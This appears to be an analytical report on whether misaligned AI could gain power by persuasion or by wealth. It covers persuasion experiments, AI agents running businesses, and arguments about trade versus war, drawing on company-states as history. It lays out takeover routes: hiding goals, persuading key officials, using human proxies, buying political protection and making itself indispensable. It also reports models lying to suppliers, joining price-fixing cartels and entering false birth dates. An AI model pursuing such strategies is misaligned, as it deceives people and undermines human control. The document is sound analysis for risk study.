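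The best human persuaders in most groups could win up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policies themselves and averaged eight hours of paid research. The canvassers, who raise money for charities and campaigns, had held a median of about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The tournament winners were roughly the top tenth of the members of the public who competed for three weeks.

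| Human persuaders | Their effect in points (95% interval) | AI's lead in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random members of the public | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| 87 winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

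The AI systems' own effect was about 13 points. The last row compares the coached debaters only with the AI systems in the same experiment, while the other rows pool all three experiments. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments beat the AI average. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders.

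Coaching helped the debaters little, if at all. They spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. It also showed them how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims, but their effect rose by only 1.0 point (interval −0.5 to 2.5), which may have been chance. Measured within each experiment, AI's lead over them fell from 6.0 points to 4.1.

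### Why the lead vanished at human speed

The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while the AI systems wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers made some of the AI systems write about 55 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending each message, those systems' lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

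The number of factual claims is the most likely explanation. An unrestricted AI system made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, and a restricted one made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. Once the researchers allowed for the number of claims, they detected no difference between human and AI persuaders. They could not tell why claims persuade people. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the argument a particular reader cares about, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

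The AI systems therefore seem to have won by writing more, and at equal length they argued about as well as a coached champion. Outside experiments, nobody makes them write more slowly, so they keep this advantage in written exchanges. The advantage may be smaller in a meeting or a phone call, where an AI system can't deliver 300 words in a second, but these experiments did not include speech.

Inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones, and how much people thought their partner had made up was almost unrelated to how much the partner actually had. The UK AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion from an earlier study, in which the training and prompting methods that made AI systems more persuasive also made them less accurate. A misaligned system that disregarded the truth would be at no disadvantage in a contest like this.

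### Small donations and fading opinions

In the fourth experiment, the researchers gave each person a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation. They compared an AI system with 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The AI system increased the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the control group (interval 16.6 to 26.0), and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence (1.5 to 11.6).

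That is a threefold difference, but it involves only pennies that the researchers had just handed out. Linch therefore thinks the comparison with professional fundraisers overstates the result. The firm had raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors in its real campaigns, or about £36.50 each. It is unknown whether an AI system could beat the firm's canvassers at persuading people to give that much of their own money.

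*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which AI systems asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. To sign, people had to go to another website and give their name and email address. A conversation with the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the next. In the first, people also gave the group behind the petition an average of 8 pence more, out of a bonus of up to £4.

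Across 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type, the effect on opinions was almost uncorrelated with the effect on signatures (correlation 0.05). Packing a conversation with facts was among the best ways to change opinions. It also increased signatures, but less than the seven other methods did. Opinions changed mainly among people who had disagreed, while signatures came mainly from people who already agreed. An AI system trying to get people to act might therefore do better to look for sympathisers than to convert opponents, and a test that measures only opinions could miss this.

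The June researchers contacted their participants again in September 2026, for most of them a median of ten months after the conversation. Among the 2,782 who rated the proposals again, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. AI's remaining lead was 1.5 points. In the donation study, people received a new £1 about four and a half months later, and there was no detectable difference in how much they gave, whoever they had talked to.

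### From a conversation to a vote

An election is a convenient test of what these numbers could do, because a small shift can decide one. Suppose 10 million people will vote and one campaign has a persuasive AI system. The votes it moves are

voters × share reached × share persuadable × effect × share of the effect left on polling day.

Suppose the campaign gets 5% of voters, or 500,000 people, into a full-length conversation, and a fifth of them hold their choice loosely enough to change it. Both shares are invented. Suppose also that the 13-point effect means 13% of those 100,000 people switch from the opponent. This is generous, because people are probably more attached to a candidate than to an opinion about a policy. The campaign then gains 13,000 votes and the opponent loses 13,000, so the margin changes by 26,000, or 0.26% of all votes cast. The second row of the table uses the 14%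 of AI's effect that remained in the ten-month follow-up.

| Situation | Net votes moved | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the last few days | 13,000 | 0.26% |
| Conversations ten months earlier | 1,820 | 0.04% |
| Last few days, and the opponent uses the same tool on as many people | 0 | 0% |
| Last few days, and the opponent reaches 4% of voters | 2,600 | 0.05% |
| Last few days, and the campaign reaches half of all voters | 130,000 | 2.6% |

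The number of voters an AI reaches matters more than how persuasive it is. Replacing the AI with elite debaters, if there were enough of them, would cut the first figure from 13,000 to about 8,300. Reaching half of voters instead of 5% would multiply that 13,000 by ten, even if the AI were no more persuasive.

Reaching people also costs money. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), Felix Simon, an Oxford academic who studies the effects of AI on society, cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI and $100 by traditional means, including the cost of reaching people. Persuading 13,000 voters would therefore cost $624,000 to $975,000 with AI, against $1.3 million traditionally. That saving would matter to a campaign manager, but it would not radically change campaigning.

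The third row, where the opponent cancels everything out, holds only if the two campaigns use separate tools or at least neutral ones. The June researchers warn that if everyone rents persuasion from the same few companies, influence could pass to those companies, which decide what their models will argue for. Influence could also pass to a misaligned system that worked for both sides, whichever campaign won, if both had come to rely on it.

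### Does laboratory success reach real decisions?

Linch sorts persuasive ability into four rough tiers:

1. The median person.
2. The median professional doing their own job, such as a salesperson selling or a diplomat negotiating.
3. The best humans, such as Zhou Enlai in diplomacy.
4. Superhuman persuasion, clearly better than the best humans in several important respects.

In short text conversations, today's AI systems are above the second tier. But Linch defines persuasion more broadly, to include building relationships over time, starting movements and changing what people think others believe. In this broader sense, Linch's best guess is that AI is between the first and second tiers. Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible effects in the world than to the experiments.

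Several observations support the lower rating. Programmers took up AI very quickly, and if AI were as good at selling as it is at programming, salespeople and marketers should have done the same. But as far as Linch can tell, they use it about as much as other office workers. As of March 2026, AI-written sales emails to strangers still did worse than those written by people. Hackers who use AI also seem to rely on it much less for tricking people than for breaking into software. And some of the most striking cases of AI influence involved older models, but if AI's ability to persuade had risen steadily, there should have been more such cases by now.

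Companies take years to adopt new tools, and Linch's essay for Forethought accepts that this might explain the limited effect of the newest models so far. But it argues that models from two years ago have had time to spread, and that the newer ones are only slightly more persuasive than GPT-4o in the same tests. These are good points, but Linch has seen no direct measurements of how much salespeople use AI. A 14-minute chat also would not show whether newer models are better at keeping up a plan for months, which is the sort of ability a takeover would need.

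Simon is less worried, for a different reason. He accepts the experimental results but thinks persuasiveness is the easy part. Getting someone's attention is hard, and changing a view they already hold is harder. The experiments paid people to read, whereas voters can scroll past a written message or a chatbot. In the largest experiment he discusses, more than 42,000 British participants talked to 19 AI models, and their views moved by about 10 points on average. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single written message.

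The June paper cites reports from 2026 that political campaigns were using AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters. It also cites a case study of the Wisconsin Supreme Court election by a company called Convos. These are evidence of demand, but they don't show how many votes changed, and a company's case study of its own market is a poor source for that. The closest thing to a proper test comes from earlier campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland, where researchers randomly assigned people to talk to an AI system that favoured one of the leading candidates. Simon reports that the conversations changed preferences more than video advertisements usually do, though these participants had also agreed to take part.

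Simon's argument is strong against a campaign that has to interrupt people, but weaker against an AI assistant, because people come to it. Hundreds of millions of people already use general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes to talk about politics. An assistant with aims of its own would already have the attention that Simon thinks is scarce, and it could influence people through ordinary answers without seeming to campaign. But it would have to do so consistently and without anyone noticing, while journalists and rival companies compared its answers with those of other assistants.

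### A few powerful people

Shifting average opinion is a different task from persuading a particular person. A campaign can ignore the 87% whose opinions don't change, but if an AI system needs a defence minister's signature on a document and she refuses, it has nobody else to ask until she leaves office.

Groups make this easier in one way, because only a majority has to be persuaded. Suppose all five members of a committee oppose a proposal, and each independently has a 48% chance of changing sides, the rate among opponents who talked to an AI system in the June experiments. The chance that at least three change sides is then about 46%. At the 34% rate of the best human groups, it is about 22%. The AI system would be about 1.4 times as likely as those groups to persuade one member, but about twice as likely to persuade a majority.

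The real odds would be much worse for the AI system. The participants were volunteers with little at stake, and some would have changed their answers anyway. Committee members have reputations and past votes to defend, and they talk to their advisers and each other. The June researchers also point out that their persuaders were all strangers to the people they talked to. Messages from friends can be unusually effective, so an AI system that is more persuasive than a stranger may not be more persuasive than an adviser who has worked with a minister for twenty years.

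It matters less here that persuasion fades. If the committee approves a merger or a treaty while its members are persuaded, their second thoughts ten months later may come too late. An AI system might therefore gain more from persuading a few people as they make a decision that is hard to reverse than from changing the opinions of millions.

### Long attachments

The experiments tested single conversations, but many people talk to the same chatbot every day, and some become attached to it. The best-known case is Spiralism, a loose spiritual movement that users developed together with GPT-4o. They drew the model into a persona in which it wrote texts and encouraged them to post these online. The texts could then draw other people's chatbots into a similar persona. Linch thinks this is more than most would-be prophets achieve, though far less than the great religious founders did. There are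 also reports of "AI psychosis", in which people develop or deepen delusions during long exchanges with a chatbot.

These cases show that some people will change their lives for a chatbot, but not that a chatbot can choose who those people are or what they do. One reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* noticed that people who professed love for a chatbot were mostly older and about four fifths women, while the young engineers who would be most useful to an AI system seemed resistant. This is one person's impression, but a following that forms by itself is unlikely to include the people who run ministries and banks, so an AI system would have to find capable helpers separately.

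Nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, and that determines whether AI can move ordinary users a long way over time. AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over about ten months, a loss of about 17% a month if the rate was steady. As a rough calculation, suppose someone has one persuasive conversation a month and each adds the full 12.9 points. Just after each conversation, they would eventually be about 74 points above where they started. That can't be right for most people, because the scale ends at 100 and they would run out of new arguments to hear. If instead each conversation only restores what has faded, they would never get more than 12.9 points above where they started. The truth is presumably somewhere between these two results, a range that runs from a minor problem to a disaster.

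*Talk2AI* (2026) is a dataset of more than 30,000 conversational turns in which the same people talked to AI systems in several waves, with persuasion measured after each session. The paper predicts that repeated conversations will change how people see the AI system and how sure they are of their beliefs, by amounts that vary from person to person. If trust builds up over time, as this report argued earlier about advice channels, single-session studies of people new to an AI system will underestimate how much it persuades long-term users.

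### Persuasion tools and stubborn beliefs

People might also use persuasive AI on themselves. Kokotajlo (2020) considered this in *Persuasion Tools*, before chatbots were popular. He expected persuasion tools to improve gradually while defences improved too, so that society's collective reasoning would get worse, but not enormously. He did not share the fear that AI-written argument would drive everyone more or less insane. He labelled all of this speculation.

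In discussion with readers, Kokotajlo said AI persuasion tools might do damage because many people would use them to become more faithful to an ideology they already held, though few would use them to adopt a strange new goal. Even an effect of a few percentage points could make ideologies stronger and harder to leave. One reader doubted that an AI system with bizarre aims could gain much from this, because its message would compete with ideas that people find more attractive, and Kokotajlo agreed. The objection is serious for a system that has to win converts to its real goals, but a system could hide those goals and promote popular beliefs that happened to suit it.

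His forecast has held up fairly well. The June experiments found a clear advantage for AI, and the follow-up found that most of that advantage faded. But he predicted that society would reason somewhat worse, not that it would lose control of its future. People who reason worse may be slower to notice that they are losing influence, so the decline could make a takeover easier without causing one.

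### How much persuasion would be enough?

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* suggests that the ability relevant to disempowerment is getting people to do something slightly crazy, such as believing that a trusted adviser is secretly working against them. An AI system wouldn't have to hypnotize anyone or convince them that 1 + 1 = 3. Kastner, who wrote a scenario in which a superintelligent system helps a company's chief executive rise to political power by persuasion, tentatively thinks that a system might need only the political ability of the best humans, combined with very good information about what everyone involved knows and wants.

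The bar is probably around Linch's third tier, but the system would also have to keep persuading people at that level for years, and do it with many powerful people at once while others tried to persuade them of the opposite. The second requirement favours AI, because one politician can't hold a thousand private conversations in an afternoon. The evidence is thinnest on the first. Nobody has shown an AI system getting a well-advised person to make a costly decision against their interests, or keeping an opinion at its new level for even a year. The longest follow-up found a shift of 1.9 points, and the most money anyone could give away was a £4 bonus.

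The persuasive effects researchers have measured fall far short of what disempowerment would need, partly because ethics committees would not let anyone test a real attempt to manipulate a minister. Linch infers from the lack of visible effects that AI is not close to the third tier, and thinks large secret operations would leave traces. That seems right for now, but the lack of visible effects is weaker evidence against a system having this ability and waiting to use it.

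How fast the gap might close is disputed. One reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggested that the human mind may already be near its best at persuasion, unlike mathematics, because persuading others has long helped people survive and have children. AI systems also get slower and noisier feedback on whether they have persuaded someone than on whether a proof is correct. The reader admitted that AI's record so far made them doubt this argument. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, thinks AI is reasonably likely to surpass the best human persuaders fairly soon, and calls persuasion a key ability in many of the earliest routes to takeover. But Linch has become more doubtful that this will happen before AI can do AI research entirely by itself. If automated research comes first, an AI system may have a good deal of money to offer by the time it can persuade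 a government minister.

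## Could an AI turn wealth into lasting power over people?

Money may be a better basis for lasting power than persuasion, if an AI system can get it, keep it and spend it as it likes. Opinions that an AI system has changed tend to drift back within a year, but a wage gives people a new reason to comply every month.

Suppose an AI system controls a company with a billion dollars to spend in a port town. It hires 500 people and directs their work. It lends to the local haulage firms on condition that they don't borrow from anyone else without its consent, much as creditors have put conditions on governments. It buys the cranes, the warehouses and the software that schedules the ships, so every importer has to accept its prices. It pays lobbyists and gives to candidates who promise to leave port charges alone. Finally, it says it might move to the next town along the coast, though it may not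 need to say so, because any councillor can work out what its departure would do to jobs and tax receipts.

Bales calls wealth by itself power-to. It becomes power over people when they have no good alternative. Workers who can find similar jobs nearby won't put up with much, and an importer who can use another port won't pay much extra. Each step in the example also relies on the law.

| Step | What the money buys | What the law has to supply |
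|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Direction of people's work | An employer who can sign contracts |
| Lending | Conditions on what borrowers do | Debts that courts will enforce |
| Buying what others depend on | Control over price and access | Ownership, and police to protect it |
| Lobbying | Influence over the rules | Someone who may lawfully lobby and donate |
| Threatening to withdraw | Concessions before any dispute | Freedom to close a business and move its money |

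Every row assumes a legal person, meaning someone or something that the law allows to own property, make contracts and go to court. Humans and companies are both legal persons.

### Who owns what an AI system earns?

No major legal system counts an AI system as a legal person, and Idaho and Utah have passed laws to rule it out. An AI system can therefore run a shop but cannot own one. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes such an arrangement at Andon Market in San Francisco. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in business, signed a three-year lease and gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000 and a company card. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and picked the staff, but Andon Labs legally employs the staff and guarantees their pay. When one worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, Andon Labs had to remind Luna of the attendance policy that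 Luna had written. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

A misaligned system could try to control wealth without legally owning it, but each way of doing so has a weakness. A human proxy could own assets on its behalf, but the proxy could keep them, and a court would side with the proxy. The system could control cryptocurrency by holding the secret key to an account, but it could not sue a thief or hold title to land or factories. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that American law lets someone set up a company, write into its founding agreement that it will do whatever a program decides, and then leave it with no human owner. Other lawyers doubt that this would work, partly because some states' laws dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days.

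Under existing law, when a client buys a program that an AI system wrote, the money goes to whoever operates the system. AI systems could therefore do most of the world's work without owning anything. To build up wealth of its own, a system would have to divert money from its operator, win over an owner, or get the law changed.

### What AI agents have earned so far

Running a vending machine has become a common test of whether AI agents can make money. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called a small office vending business a good preliminary test of AI's ability to "manage and acquire economic resources".

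Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* simulates a vending machine business. A model starts with $500 and has a year to run one machine. It finds suppliers online, negotiates with them by email and pays $2 a day for the site. Some suppliers cheat or go out of business, and customers demand refunds. As of September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had done best, with an average final balance of $15,515. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, roughly four times as much. The best score had been rising by about $822 a month. At that rate, AI would need nearly five more years to match the human figure, though assuming a constant rate makes this a crude forecast.

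More capable models do not always do better. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth in a test of running a vending machine for a year, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. It recognised the test, suspected that its customers and suppliers were fake, and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices.

Some of the profits came from dishonesty. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its last distributor had charged about 21% less than it had really paid. The previous model, Opus 5, proposed or joined price-fixing cartels in all six of its games against other AI systems, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it. GPT-6 Astra, the top scorer, never lied, so an AI system can do well in this simulation without cheating, though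 it may still choose to cheat.

Results with real shops are much worse. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a shop in Anthropic's office. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) reports that the first phase lost money through mistakes and discounts that customers exploited. The second phase went better, but Anthropic had changed the model, instructions, tools and roles together, so nobody knows which changes helped. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recalls that Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded a similar AI-run machine to give away its entire stock. An AI system that customers can manipulate this easily would not keep a fortune for long.

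AI agents have not done better at running larger businesses. At a café in Stockholm, an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, arranged electricity, advertised for staff and got permits for outdoor seating. But *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the café took in only $5,700 in its first month or so and spent over $16,000, some of it on 3,000 rubber gloves. An Andon Labs employee blamed the agent's limited memory, which made it forget earlier orders. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that in November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days, and the fees for running the AI often matched or exceeded the day's revenue. Andon Market had not made a profit by August either.

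In the latest test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI systems invent businesses and compete to make the most real profit. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five businesses with $1,000 apiece. Together the businesses made 12 sales worth about $826 and lost $2,742, not counting the cost of running the models. Claude made 11 of the sales but lost an average of $203 per business because it spent heavily on advertising. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but came first because it lost only $89.

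The AIs' lack of legal personality also hindered them. Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf and asked for human help 21 times. Gemini twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms, while Claude refused to enter a false one.

This test was harsh, since few businesses make a profit in three days and the rules banned unsolicited sales messages. Shopkeeping may also be a poor guide to how an AI system would get rich, since AI is much better at programming and mathematics than at managing stock. But an AI system that wanted to own a large part of an economy would have to do much of what these agents did badly, such as keeping track of its commitments, judging demand and resisting tricks. No evidence so far shows that an AI system can build even a modest fortune without human support.

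### Trade or war?

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, argues that even if a future system could turn wealth into lasting power over people, it would probably rather get rich within the law than seize power. He was responding to a common picture of takeover, in which a misaligned system hides its aims while it is weak and strikes when it is strong. Barnett put the chance of a catastrophic takeover within 50 years at about 10%, partly because several AI systems of similar strength would probably check one another, and partly because even a system that could win a war would usually have better options.

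War destroys things that the winner could have used, and the attacker might lose. Barnett adds that people who are easy to defeat also pose little threat, so an attacker gains little by defeating them. The rest of the world could band together and take everything a small town owns. Barnett thinks morality is only part of the reason it doesn't, because even purely selfish people would lose more by organising the theft and fighting the townspeople than they would gain.

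His comparison can be put as a formula. Let s be the share of the world's wealth that a system expects to gain by lawful trade, p its chance of winning a war, and c the share of all wealth that the war would destroy. If the system cares only about how much it ends up with, and losing would leave it nothing, then trade is better when

s > p × (1 − c).

Suppose an AI system has a 90% chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of the world's wealth. It could then expect to end up with 72% of the original wealth, on average, by fighting. It would keep the peace if it expected to gain 95% by trade, but it would fight if it expected to gain only 50%. A system that disliked risk would fight less readily. Still, Barnett's argument for peace is most convincing for a system that expects to own nearly everything, which would leave people with very little.

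Bales reaches a similar conclusion. An AI system that wants people's labour can pay them, and one that fears they will shut it down may only need to keep them away from a few dangerous technologies. If it used force, people would retaliate with whatever AI systems they still controlled, and perhaps with help from rival systems. Trade also gives both sides more to lose from war, since fighting would interrupt it.

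But Bales cites research finding that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, while their trade with many other countries can make it more likely, because each then depends less on any single partner. By analogy, he suggests that trade may do most to keep the peace if there is only one advanced AI system. Barnett expects many competing systems, which could trade with one another and would not need human customers, so trade might do less to keep the peace in his scenario.

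The cost of war could also fall. The historian Azar Gat argues that war was profitable for most of history, at least for rulers, because investment returned so little. By one estimate, roads, irrigation and other improvements raised Roman output per head by perhaps 25% over three centuries, while conquest increased the population under Roman rule from about 5 million to more than 60 million. Industry reversed this, because modern war destroys the factories and kills the skilled workers that make a country worth taking. Some of Barnett's critics reply that advanced AI could reverse it again. An AI system that could rebuild quickly and make unlimited copies of its best workers would lose much less in a war, so c would be small.

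### Wealth that a government can take

The most serious objection to Barnett is that AI systems might not be able to keep their wealth. If they came to own more than 95% of the world's capital within a few years but had no part in politics, human governments might well tax it away or seize it. Most wealth exists as entries in registers of shares, land and bank deposits, and governments control those registers or the people who keep them, so a court order can freeze a billion dollars in an afternoon.

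An AI system could foresee this. If q is its chance of keeping what it earns, trade is better only when

q × s > p × (1 − c).

With the figures above and s at 95%, a one-in-four chance of confiscation lowers the left-hand side to about 71%, just enough to make war the better choice. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. People might sincerely promise not to seize the wealth, but the AI system couldn't rely on that promise because the next government could break it.

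The system might also expect its advantage to be temporary, because its makers could replace it with a newer model that had different goals, or learn how to make AI systems reliably share human aims. It would then have reason to use its advantage quickly, and a quick transfer of power is hard to negotiate. Barnett accepted that this was a real problem and a much better argument for expecting a sudden, violent takeover than the others he had heard. He proposes adapting institutions before the pressure builds, for instance by giving AI systems legal rights so that they have less reason to revolt. He thinks existing institutions are probably flexible enough.

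The objection depends on how fast the AI's wealth grows. An AI system that started with $1 billion and doubled its wealth every year would take about 19 years to reach $500 trillion, roughly all the private wealth in the world today. To get there in five years, it would have to double its wealth every three months. Slower growth would give governments more time to notice the AI's wealth, but also give voters more time to get used to it.

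### Could an AI system buy protection first?

An AI that wanted to avoid having its money confiscated could spend some of it on political influence before it became conspicuously rich. Lobbying doesn't seem expensive. American companies and interest groups spend roughly $4 billion a year lobbying the federal government, whose budget is about $7 trillion. Spending is this low either because influence is very cheap or because there is a limit to how much of it anyone can buy.

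The history of human fortunes gives some reason to think that an AI could keep its wealth. In democracies the poorer majority could vote to take the property of the rich, but it rarely does. Many voters own homes or have pensions invested in shares, many think people are entitled to what they own, and many fear that confiscation would damage the economy.

AI systems that openly owned 95% of capital would have much less of this protection. Their share of today's wealth, divided equally, would be about $59,000 for every person alive. A politician's proposal to hand it out would be popular, and lobbying would probably do less to stop it, since lobbying probably works best on matters that few voters follow.

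Buying influence can also provoke a government. Mikhail Khodorkovsky, then Russia's richest man, gave money to several political parties. In 2003 the police arrested him on charges of fraud and tax evasion, and a state-owned rival ended up with the main part of his oil company, Yukos. Courts in many other countries would have protected him better. But an AI system would need protection from every government with jurisdiction over a large part of its wealth, through every change of leadership.

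An AI might do better to hide its wealth behind human owners, such as companies and pension funds that voters already accept, because governments could act against anything it owned openly. But those owners could then turn against it. Political influence would reduce the danger from governments but do little about the danger from the owners.

An AI could protect itself from both government seizure and a disloyal proxy by making itself indispensable. If only one AI system knew how to run a country's electricity grid, a government that seized the grid couldn't operate it, and neither could the proxy. The system's security would then come from people's dependence on it, whoever legally owned the grid. A government could prevent this by keeping engineers who can run the grid by hand, or a competing AI system that can take over. It would have to do so early, when the expense still seemed unnecessary.

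Buying political influence first could therefore solve the problem only if the influence amounted to a lasting hold on government, or if people came to depend on the system too heavily to risk breaking with it. Money can help with both, but wealth alone is not enough for either.

### Would a lawful loss of control be wrong?

Suppose AI systems lawfully came to own almost everything, and nobody took it back. Barnett asks people who find this alarming to imagine silicon robots that behave exactly like humans and feel happiness and pain in the same way. If such robots gradually earned most of the world's wealth, he sees no good reason to object, since we let humans grow rich by lawful means. He thinks anyone who worries about a peaceful AI takeover should therefore name a morally relevant difference between those robots and the AI systems they fear. He doesn't think it is enough that AI systems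 might have different values or might one day turn on people, because groups of humans also differ in their values and have committed genocide against one another.

This is a fair challenge to anyone who objects only because AI systems aren't human. One critic accepted the example but replied that people, as the makers of AI systems, have responsibilities to the future. If an oracle told us that a nursery of babies would grow up to be extremely influential, the critic argued, we should take unusual care over their upbringing. The critic also feared that AI systems which had taken over peacefully might decide humans used too many resources, then lawfully reduce people's rights and numbers until only a small population remained, in something like a nature reserve.

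Even without such a decision, people could end up very poor. Barnett has described powerful AI systems gaining 99.999% of all wealth through trade. The remaining 0.001% of today's wealth would be about 60 cents per person, so the world would have to be about 16,000 times richer for everyone to have $10,000. Barnett replies that what matters is whether people can afford a home and a livable environment, and that a much richer world could make this easy. That is plausible for goods the economy can produce more of, but less so for land, where AI systems could outbid people.

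Barnett's robots differ from a misaligned AI system in at least two relevant ways. His robots are no more likely than a human stranger to have hidden goals, while a misaligned system would probably have to conceal its goals to get contracts. Also, nobody knows whether today's AI systems, or their successors, can feel anything. If they can't, no one's gain would make up for what people lost.

A lawful loss of control would be a wrong if the AI system gained its position by deceiving the people it dealt with, even if every contract was valid. It would also be a wrong if people sold their assets one by one, at fair prices, and found that they had given up control of their future without ever deciding to. If they understood what they were giving up and agreed to it, Barnett would have a good case for calling it merely a change, although their descendants would have to live with a decision they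 had no part in.

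## Did chartered companies come to rule states without conquering them?

An AI system would probably need a lasting hold on government to keep a fortune, and some businesses have gained one. From the 17th century, European rulers licensed trading companies that went on to govern large parts of Asia and North America. Scholars now call these firms, which were run for their investors' profit, company-states. A charter from a monarch or parliament gave each one a monopoly on certain trade in one part of the world, along with powers that usually belong to governments. It could found colonies, run courts, mint coins, collect taxes, negotiate treaties and, outside Europe, wage war.

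The English East India Company, founded in 1600, eventually ruled about a fifth of the world's population. Like an AI system, it had no body of its own. Lord Thurlow, who presided over the trial of one of its governors, complained that corporations have "neither bodies to be punished nor souls to be condemned". The historian William Dalrymple quotes him in *How the world's most powerful company was dismantled* (DT Next, 2026).

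In Bengal, India's richest province, the East India Company bought its trading privileges and gained its first puppet ruler largely by conspiracy. But it took control of the province's taxes only after winning a major battle, and it needed a large army to keep that control. Its rise there is therefore not strong evidence that an AI system could come to rule through trade, gifts and treaties alone.

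### Why companies did better than kings

Phillips and Sharman (2020), in *Company-states and the creation of the global international system*, argue that Europeans mostly lacked the military strength to impose themselves on others until the middle or late 19th century. In the 17th century, the Mughal emperor ruled about 100 million people in India and commanded hundreds of thousands of cavalry. The East India Company could not have challenged him, so it made deals with him.

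Phillips and Sharman attribute the companies' success to their organisation. Merchants had traditionally pooled their money for a single voyage, and each was liable for its debts with everything he owned. A company-state had a permanent stock of capital, so it could survive a lost ship or a bad year and wait decades for a return. It also kept its own ships and soldiers, which gave it cheaper and more reliable protection than merchants could hire, and it used them to attack competitors.

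Distance made employees hard to control. The Company let its staff in Asia buy shares and trade on their own account, so many of them grew rich when it did. The Hudson's Bay Company, which traded furs in North America, paid bonuses, searched its supply ships and intercepted private letters. By contrast, Portugal sent royal officials to its Asian ports for three-year terms, and they often diverted the king's income to themselves.

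Company-states were also good at making local bargains. Because a company did not directly represent a king, it could pose as a humble petitioner in one place and as an overlord in another without embarrassing anyone at home. The kings of France, Denmark and Portugal also set up companies, but these failed because the kings would not give investors real control.

This account convincingly explains why company-states beat other Europeans, but it explains less about how they came to rule Asians. Although the companies lacked military superiority, they used violence extensively wherever they could get away with it. Phillips and Sharman also write that the East India Company relied far more on armies once Mughal power declined in the 18th century.

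### Buying a privilege and making a nawab

The Company made its most valuable early gain in Bengal without fighting, through an embassy it sent in 1715 under John Surman to the emperor Farrukhsiyar in Delhi. *The Company-State* (Stern 2011) describes 160 wagons of presents and other stores, and a clockmaker whose only job was to look after the clocks among the gifts. The presents were worth 200,000 rupees, then £22,500 to £25,000. In Delhi the embassy spent more each month than the Company's base at Calcutta spent on its garrison.

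A year and a half later, Surman had obtained nothing and was about to leave. Then, the story goes, the embassy's surgeon cured the emperor of an illness. Stern is cautious about this story, because people told a similar one about an earlier Company surgeon. The embassy also kept giving presents, and the Company's office in Bombay threatened to stop trading from the port of Surat and end its convoys to Arabia. In 1717 the emperor gave the Company what it wanted, which Banglapedia's *Farrukh Siyar's Farman* describes as a right to trade free of tax, chiefly in Bengal, Bihar and Orissa.

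The Company won its trading privilege with gifts, a useful service and a threat to take business elsewhere, and an AI system could try all three. The privilege did not give the Company power to govern, and it caused trouble. It covered only the Company's own trade, as Banglapedia's *Dastak* explains, but employees also used the Company's permits for their private business. Each time they did, the nawab, the ruler of Bengal, lost revenue.

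The Company had also built forts, including one at Madras, finished in 1644, and later Fort William in Calcutta. From 1748 it raised regular units of sepoys, Indian soldiers trained in the European manner. When war with France began in 1756, the new nawab, Siraj-ud-Daulah, told the Company to stop its military preparations. It refused, and he captured Fort William. By February 1757 the Company and the British Army had retaken Calcutta by force, and the following month the Company's commander, Robert Clive, seized a French fort nearby.

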